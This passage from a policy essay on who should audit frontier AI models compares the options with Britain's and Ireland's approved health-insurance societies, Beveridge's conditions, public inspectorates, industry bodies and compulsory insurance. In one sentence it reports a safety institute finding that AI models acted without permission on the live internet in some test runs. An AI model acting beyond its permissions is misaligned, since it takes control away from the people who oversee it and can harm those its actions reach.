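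The states would have a similar problem on a smaller scale. California cannot charge auditors more than it costs to run the register, and those fees will pay for clerks but probably not for engineers who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Illinois's emergency management agency will receive redacted audit reports, but the act gives it no clear role in supervising the auditors who write them.

Congress would get some independent information from its audit office, which would report each year on how many IVOs there were and whether they were really independent of the AI industry. These reports could show legislators that the market was too small or too close to its clients, but they would not show the Under Secretary whether a particular assessment was right.

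### Depending on auditors the state cannot judge

State control could also weaken while the formal powers stayed the same. An official who can't test a model has to rely on the IVO's account of it. After a few years the IVO would have had inside access to several generations of models that the official had only read about. The Under Secretary could still revoke the IVO's licence but would have trouble knowing when to revoke it, or who could take over the work.

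Britain came to depend on its societies too. In 1926 the Royal Commission pointed out that they were already established, with organisations across the country and staff trained in an intricate job. The Commission put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to abolish them. Two years later, Gage said it would be "sheer folly" for the minister to override the insured or the doctors.

But the British state could check the societies' figures itself. It had its own auditors from the start, and the Government Actuary could estimate a society's liabilities without relying on the society's officers. These officials had incomplete information, but it was enough to tell whether a society was solvent, and ministers could use it against the societies when they wanted savings.

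The FRONTIER Act would not give the Under Secretary an equivalent staff. It provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. These would help if their members knew the subject and had no stake in the decision, but such people are scarce. A small permanent team of government testers, with its own computing power and access to the models, would be a safer basis for licensing. The Under Secretary should have this team in place before granting the first licence, because the largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of that date.

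## Whether to replace private intermediaries with a public body

An official inquiry in 1926 recommended keeping the approved societies, but another in 1942 recommended ending them, and they were gone by July 1948. The Irish Free State merged its societies into one in 1933. None of these decisions rested mainly on proof that the societies did their work badly, whereas the usual argument for a public body to audit AI is that private auditors will perform poorly.

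### The majority and the minority of 1926

The majority of the Royal Commission on National Health Insurance considered whether the societies should keep managing their own money or whether a common fund should pay everyone's benefits. It thought a common fund would reduce the societies to paying agents with no financial responsibility for what they did, and that the societies would then have to be abolished. It also thought merging all the scheme's resources would create as much discontent as it removed, because some people considered unequal benefits fair.

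The Commission then asked whether the societies worked so badly that they should be replaced. It had heard evidence of extravagance and of shortcomings in the payment of benefits, but it attributed these to "human weaknesses" that any organisation would show. Its recommendation to keep the societies applied only to the scheme as it stood. Nobody had asked it to consider unifying social insurance, and it accepted that unforeseen developments might reopen the question.

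The four members who signed the minority report agreed that the societies were generally run to a high standard, and blamed the system for most of the faults. They wanted county and county borough councils to pay the cash benefits. Each area would at first work much like an approved society, with its own valuation, and a central fund could even out differences between areas.

The minority preferred councils to the societies for several reasons. Councils already cared for mothers and infants, while a society's interest in a mother ended once it had paid her maternity benefit. Insured people could vote for their councillors but had no real control over the largest societies. Councils could act on the bad housing or water that made people ill. The minority also argued that a national scheme should not supply "cream to the fat and skim milk to the lean".

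The minority also doubted that financial responsibility encouraged good work. A miners' society in deficit had to prove it was strict before it could draw on central money, while a society of healthy people could be lax. The minority found only one witness, a representative of employers' provident funds, whose evidence showed the incentive serving the Act's purpose. He said employers had improved working conditions to reduce claims.

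### One society for Ireland

Ireland began with more than 120 approved societies and still had 65 in 1933, when its government proposed to merge them into a single Unified Society. A Senate committee took evidence that June, and the Irish parliament (the Oireachtas) published it in *National Health Insurance Bill, 1933* (1933).

L. J. Duffy, the secretary of a trade union society, supported the merger although his own society could afford additional benefits. He called freedom of choice a "fetish". A servant in his house had changed societies three times without knowing it, because her agent had switched employers and taken his members' cards with him. More seriously, the societies' membership had grown by 1 per cent between 1923 and 1931, while their spending on benefits had grown by 65 per cent. Officials forecast a deficiency of £280,000 by the end of 1933.

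It was unclear what that figure meant. Duffy's written statement said the deficiency was in one group of societies, but under questioning he said it would remain even if all the societies pooled their funds. A merger could use other societies' surpluses to cover a deficiency in one group, but it couldn't cover a deficiency in the combined funds. Senator Dowdall doubted the forecast itself. In 1930 Duffy's society had received 28s 2d a head in contributions for its men and paid out 29s 2d in benefits, but Dowdall pointed out that the state had refunded about 6s 5d of the benefits. For women the society had received 23s 10d and paid out 32s 9d, and the state's share was too small to cover the difference.

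Duffy wanted the merger mainly to make administration and benefits uniform. He did not expect it to reduce the cost of benefits. The Irish scheme provided no medical treatment, so some people saw a doctor only to get a certificate, for which the doctor might earn 3d or 4d.

M. P. O'Donnell spoke for an association of 46 societies that covered 76 per cent of the insured population. He blamed the deficits on unemployment, evasion of contributions and an underestimate of women's sickness, not on the societies. His association had opposed a merger in 1924 but gave way after the minister rejected its alternatives. It expected proper compensation for officials who lost their jobs, and O'Donnell said the societies had not merged voluntarily because they had no power to pay it. In April a member of the lower house had told the Oireachtas that nobody had experience of unification and that merging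 some societies might have solved part of the problem.

The merger went ahead under the *National Health Insurance Act, 1933* (Irish Statute Book, 1933). On the day of transfer, each society stopped its health insurance business, its members joined the Unified Society and its insurance staff lost their posts. The compensation and the cost of the move had to come out of an administration allowance of at most 4s 5d a member each year, according to a Senate debate that July (Oireachtas, 1933). The forecast deficit had made the merger urgent, and compensation had made it acceptable to the people who could most easily have obstructed it. The Unified Society lasted until 1950, when the Minister for Social Welfare took over its work.

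### Beveridge's case against the societies

By 1942 the government was considering social insurance as a whole, which the Royal Commission had not been asked to do. Beveridge concluded that the approved society system had "served its purpose and had its day".

His main argument was that unequal benefits conflicted with a national minimum, an income that everyone could live on when ill. The additional benefits that rewarded careful management had to be worth spending compulsory contributions on, but not so important that everyone should have them. Once the state promised everyone a decent minimum, very few benefits met both conditions.

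Most of the large groups of societies accepted uniform sick pay, and all of them wanted dental and eye treatment for everyone. But several wanted to keep their separate finances, so Beveridge asked what they would do with their surpluses. They suggested maternity grants, pay for the first days of an illness, relief of distress, treatment for rheumatism, convalescent homes and nursing. He replied that 85 per cent of the money then allocated to additional benefits went on things that nearly every witness wanted to make universal. Less than £900,000 a year was allocated to the other benefits, and higher contributions would make the surpluses larger. He also asked why nurses and treatment for rheumatism should go to the healthiest groups.

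Beveridge's other argument was that the system was costly and inconvenient. It duplicated offices and valuations, and he described separate authorities for sickness, unemployment and industrial injury, each with its own procedures and rules of appeal, and each trying to pass doubtful claims to another. A member could get state and voluntary sick pay from the same society, but he thought this a minor advantage that the state could preserve in another way.

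The first argument was stronger because the societies had largely conceded it. Once they accepted equal benefits, they could give little reason for keeping their finances separate. The Trades Union Congress and two of the smaller groups of societies accepted abolition, but the main friendly society conference, the industrial companies' societies and the Prudential opposed it.

The National Insurance Act 1946 ended the system. From 5 July 1948 a government ministry paid sickness benefit directly. Friendly societies could continue their voluntary insurance, but Parliament did not adopt Beveridge's plan to let some of them pay state benefits as agents.

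### Would AI auditors meet Beveridge's conditions?

In that rejected plan, Beveridge set five conditions under which a state might trust a private agent without giving it separate finances. AI auditors would have trouble meeting most of them.

A society had to put its own money at stake by paying a substantial sickness benefit from its members' voluntary contributions, in reasonable proportion to the state benefit it handled. If it paid 5s a week of its own on top of 20s from the state, each week of an unjustified claim would cost it 5s. An AI auditor has nothing comparable at stake, and the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from most lawsuits.

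A bond could fill the gap. In the earlier example, with every audit re-examined and an 80 per cent chance of detection, a penalty above $7.5 million outweighed the gain from leniency. An auditor could put up $8 million and lose it if a re-examination found that it had knowingly written an unsupported report. A bond forfeited only after a catastrophe would deter leniency much less. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1 per cent a year, the expected cost to the auditor would be $8,000 a year. Small specialists might not have $8 million, but a regulator could build up the bond by holding back part of each fee.

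Beveridge wanted an efficient system of visiting sick members wherever they were, so that the agent would not have to rely on paperwork. The equivalent for an auditor is access to models wherever the developer runs them, including inside the company, and the right to return between reports. The FRONTIER Act's continuing assessment comes closer to this than Illinois's annual audit.

**Effective self-government.** A society's members were the people it served. The public cannot join an AI auditor, and counting its clients as members would put developers in charge. The condition was meant to give control to those who would suffer from bad work, so the best equivalent may be board members whom a public body appoints. A formal right of control can achieve very little, as when societies with a million members held meetings of fifty people.

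If auditors had to be nonprofit and have no tie to a profit-making body, METR would meet the first condition. Commercial auditors and accountancy firms would not, and excluding them would leave fewer auditors when they are already scarce. A ban on selling other services to audit clients would exclude fewer auditors and still address the danger that most worried Beveridge, generosity meant to win other business.

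**Registration.** Beveridge wanted agents to register as friendly societies or trade unions, or to conform substantially to the requirements for registration. AI auditors could easily meet such a rule, and California will soon have a register. But Beveridge also wanted the ministry to check that an agent's voluntary business was sound, so that official recognition would not draw customers to a failing society. An official title for AI auditors could likewise mislead customers if the state did not check the firms that held it.

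### A public inspectorate

The proposals for AI differ in who examines the developer and who bears the cost of a mistake.

| Option | Who examines the developer? | Who could stop a release? | Does the examiner lose money if it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspectorate | Officials, or third parties they supervise | A government agency | Not usually |
| Divided system | Officials for the most dangerous capabilities, private auditors for the rest | A government agency, if the law allows | Private auditors might, if the law penalises them |
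| Industry body | The body or evaluators it accredits | The body, subject to a federal agency | Only if the law makes it liable |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer or an auditor it hires | Nobody directly, but a developer could not operate without cover | Yes, up to the limit of the policy |

In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly's privacy committee, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulating AI on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. But Amodei would let "a qualified third party" do the testing, so his plan would keep private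 testers and put a public authority above them.

The case for a public authority is that it has no clients to lose. Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural fault could fly, and that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials. AI developers, by contrast, decide what counts as passing. A public inspectorate could also use secret intelligence, apply one standard to every developer and order a halt.

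The main difficulty is expertise. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an early version of SB 813, arguing that seven commissioners could not know enough about AI in health care, finance, transport and every other field. This objection is weaker against an agency that tests for only four dangers, and governments can build some of the expertise. In August 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. But the FRONTIER Act authorises no budget for the office that would supervise assessors, let alone for one that did the testing itself.

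An inspectorate would have other weaknesses. If it overlooked a danger, there might be no second examiner to catch it. Ministers might press it to approve a model they wanted for defence, or to obstruct a company they disliked. Aviation regulation is not purely public, as the 737 MAX case showed, and an AI agency that copied it could also come to depend on the companies' own engineers.

### Public tests for the worst dangers

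Stein and colleagues would divide audits between public and private auditors according to the danger. They studied nine industries and derived three questions for legislators. The first is how critical the audit is, judging by the possible harm, the uncertainty, the difficulty of checking and the secrecy of the information. The second is who has the skills and resources to do it, or could build them efficiently. The third is which kind of auditor has the independence and capacity required, given the first two answers.

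For frontier AI, they propose that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern national security, need access to a model's internals or reveal sensitive weaknesses. Private auditors could examine a company's governance and security, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers. A public body would accredit these auditors and punish bad work.

This would need a much larger staff than the six or seven people in the earlier example, who only read reports. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of public staff, and that a single threat might need up to a dozen. A separate team of twelve for each of Amodei's four areas at each of six developers would total 288 people. If each team covered three developers in turn, 96 would be enough. At America's Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly, more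 than 70 per cent of the auditing staff are technical specialists, so an AI agency could not fill most of these posts with generalists.

The staffing estimates are rough. The study also assumed, plausibly, that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk, so it cannot prove that public testing would catch more dangers.

Its history of other industries is more useful. In several of them, including aviation, public bodies first got access to companies' information and learned from it, then wrote standard guidelines, and later left more of the auditing to private firms. Britain's health insurance went the other way, from private societies to a ministry. A legislator could follow the first route with AI, starting with public tests of the worst dangers and handing tests to private auditors once they became routine. Having run the tests themselves, officials could judge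 the auditors' work.

### An industry body under federal oversight

Some AI companies and lawmakers favour a body like FINRA, the private regulator of US brokerages, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version could update its tests roughly as fast as the industry changes, draw on the companies' own experts and expel a developer that broke its rules. The government would keep the final say on serious decisions.

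The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that this division of labour would last. When Congress gave stock exchanges wide powers to govern themselves in 1934, the SEC was meant to hold its own powers in reserve. By 1975 Congress had found gaps in the exchanges' performance and given the SEC much more control over their rules and discipline. The approved societies also came under growing state control.

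American constitutional law adds a further problem, because Congress cannot give a private body coercive power without government oversight. A federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member by a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would need similar review. Reviews take time, though, and speed was one of the main reasons for preferring a private body.

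The Cato Institute proposes several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for cyberattacks could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. A federal centre for AI standards would set the minimum tests. Coercive power would stay with the government, which would either make decisions to block a model or exclude a company, or review them before they took effect. But a frontier model can be dangerous in several fields at once, and no existing agency is an obvious choice to oversee the risk of loss of control. Developers might also try to have their models assessed by whichever body was easiest to satisfy.

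The small number of AI developers is a further obstacle. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it depends little on any one of them. If half a dozen AI developers funded an industry body and supplied most of its experts, each would have great influence over the rules for all of them. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* argues more broadly that private governance can work for most technologies but that AI is different.

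### Compulsory insurance

Insurance comes closest to meeting Beveridge's first condition. If developers had to insure against the harm their models could cause, an insurer that trusted a careless developer would lose its own money. AI Frontiers therefore prefers mandatory insurance to letting developers choose their auditors.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the fullest defence of private intermediaries. Trout works for an AI insurer but did the research before joining it. He cites the United States, where insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories after the law made employers clearly liable for workplace accidents in the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. British employers who improved working conditions to reduce sickness claims had a similar incentive.

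Trout also argues that insurers can price rare disasters when they know they are covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate such risks better than officials, but reactors change slowly compared with AI models, and one success does not show that insurers could price a loss of control over AI, which has never happened.

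The present insurance market is far from ready. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from ordinary company policies. Specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million of cover per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. A fault in one widely used model could also cause losses at thousands of companies at once, which defeats the usual practice of spreading risk among customers.

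Capping an insurer's payout also weakens its reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, about what the NotPetya cyberattack cost worldwide in 2017. The expected loss is $10 million a year. An insurer that covers only the first $300 million would lose that amount whether the damage was $300 million or $1 trillion. Its share of the expected loss is $300,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that each year on removing the danger.

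Insurers may also compete by asking few questions. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Trout adds that, after an attack, some insurers provided lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the policyholder to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the legal risk but made it harder to learn from the attack.

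Supporters have several answers to the shortage of cover:

- Developers could form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that they own together. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that sharing liability would give each company a reason to watch its competitors' safety. But one catastrophe could exhaust a fund with so few members, and the companies under inspection would own the inspector.
- Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make such cover compulsory. The bonds would raise more capital, although somebody would still have to estimate the risk.
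- The government could itself insure developers and charge each according to its risk, as Trout (2024) proposed. It has more money than any insurer, but it would need much the same expertise as a public inspectorate, and Trout accepts that even a government could not pay for an existential disaster.

Insurance would not remove the need for auditors either. CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations, because insurers cannot see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist. An auditor hired by the insurer would have a client who lost money when a report was too favourable. Compulsory insurance therefore looks more useful for changing who chooses the auditor than for replacing public control of catastrophic risk. It would suit frequent, moderate harms best, because insurers could learn from the claims and afford to pay them.

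### Equal benefits and the weakest developer

The argument that ended the approved societies applies only loosely to AI auditors. Workers could compare the sick pay they received from different societies, but AI auditors give the public no individual benefits to compare. A catastrophe at any developer could harm any citizen, so having one strict auditor and one lenient one would not protect some citizens while leaving others exposed.

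The nearest equivalent to Beveridge's national minimum is a minimum safety standard for every developer. Hadfield and Freedman, who support competing auditors, accept that only a government can impose one on everybody. The argument for covering every developer is more about reducing risk than about fairness. If six developers each have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is about 0.6 per cent. If one of them has a 1 per cent chance instead, the total is about 1.5 per cent. Halving the risk at the other five would then reduce the total only to about 1.25 per cent, while bringing the sixth up to their standard would return it to about 0.6 per cent.

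A common minimum also does less damage to private AI auditing than it did to the approved societies. Equal benefits removed the surplus that gave a society a reason to be careful, whereas auditors who apply an equal safety standard still have their fees, their penalties and their incentive to find a better test. A legislature can therefore require equal standards without abolishing private auditors, although it has to make sure that auditors apply them equally.

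### When to replace a market of auditors

Failures that survive other remedies are a better reason for abolition. If auditors favour the developers that choose them, the state should first try assigning auditors and re-examining their work. It should consider a public body if it then sees one or more of these signs:

- **Unsupported reports remain common.** Suppose the regulator re-examines twelve assessment reports a year. If only 5 per cent of all reports were unsupported, it would find three or more among the twelve in about one year in fifty. Two such years in a row would be hard to blame on bad luck.
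- **The regulator cannot punish anyone.** An auditor that keeps its licence after serious failures, because no one else can do the work, already has a monopoly. A public monopoly would at least answer to the government.
- **Verdicts depend on the auditor.** The regulator could give the same evidence to several auditors. If they kept reaching different conclusions about whether a developer met the standard, the public would not have the common minimum that the law promised.
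- **The state is paying for the work twice.** In the earlier example, re-examination added $1 million to a $4 million audit. If a reliable check came to cost nearly $4 million, officials might as well do the first examination themselves.
- **Developers withhold evidence from private auditors but not from officials.** A public body with legal powers to demand records would then have an advantage that no change to fees or licences could supply.

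A single accident would be weaker evidence, because a good auditor can be unlucky and a public inspector could have missed the same fault. There is also little point in abolishing the market before officials can do the job. They could show that they can by carrying out several full examinations alongside private auditors and comparing the results.

In 1926 the approved societies were already established, so the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to abolish them. AI auditors are not yet established, but by the time there is enough evidence to judge them they may be, and they may have employees and clients who would resist a change, as the Irish societies' officials did until they were offered compensation. Legislators could prepare now by requiring, as a condition of every licence, that an auditor's records, test methods and notes pass to the regulator if its work ends, and by letting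 the regulator hire the auditor's staff.
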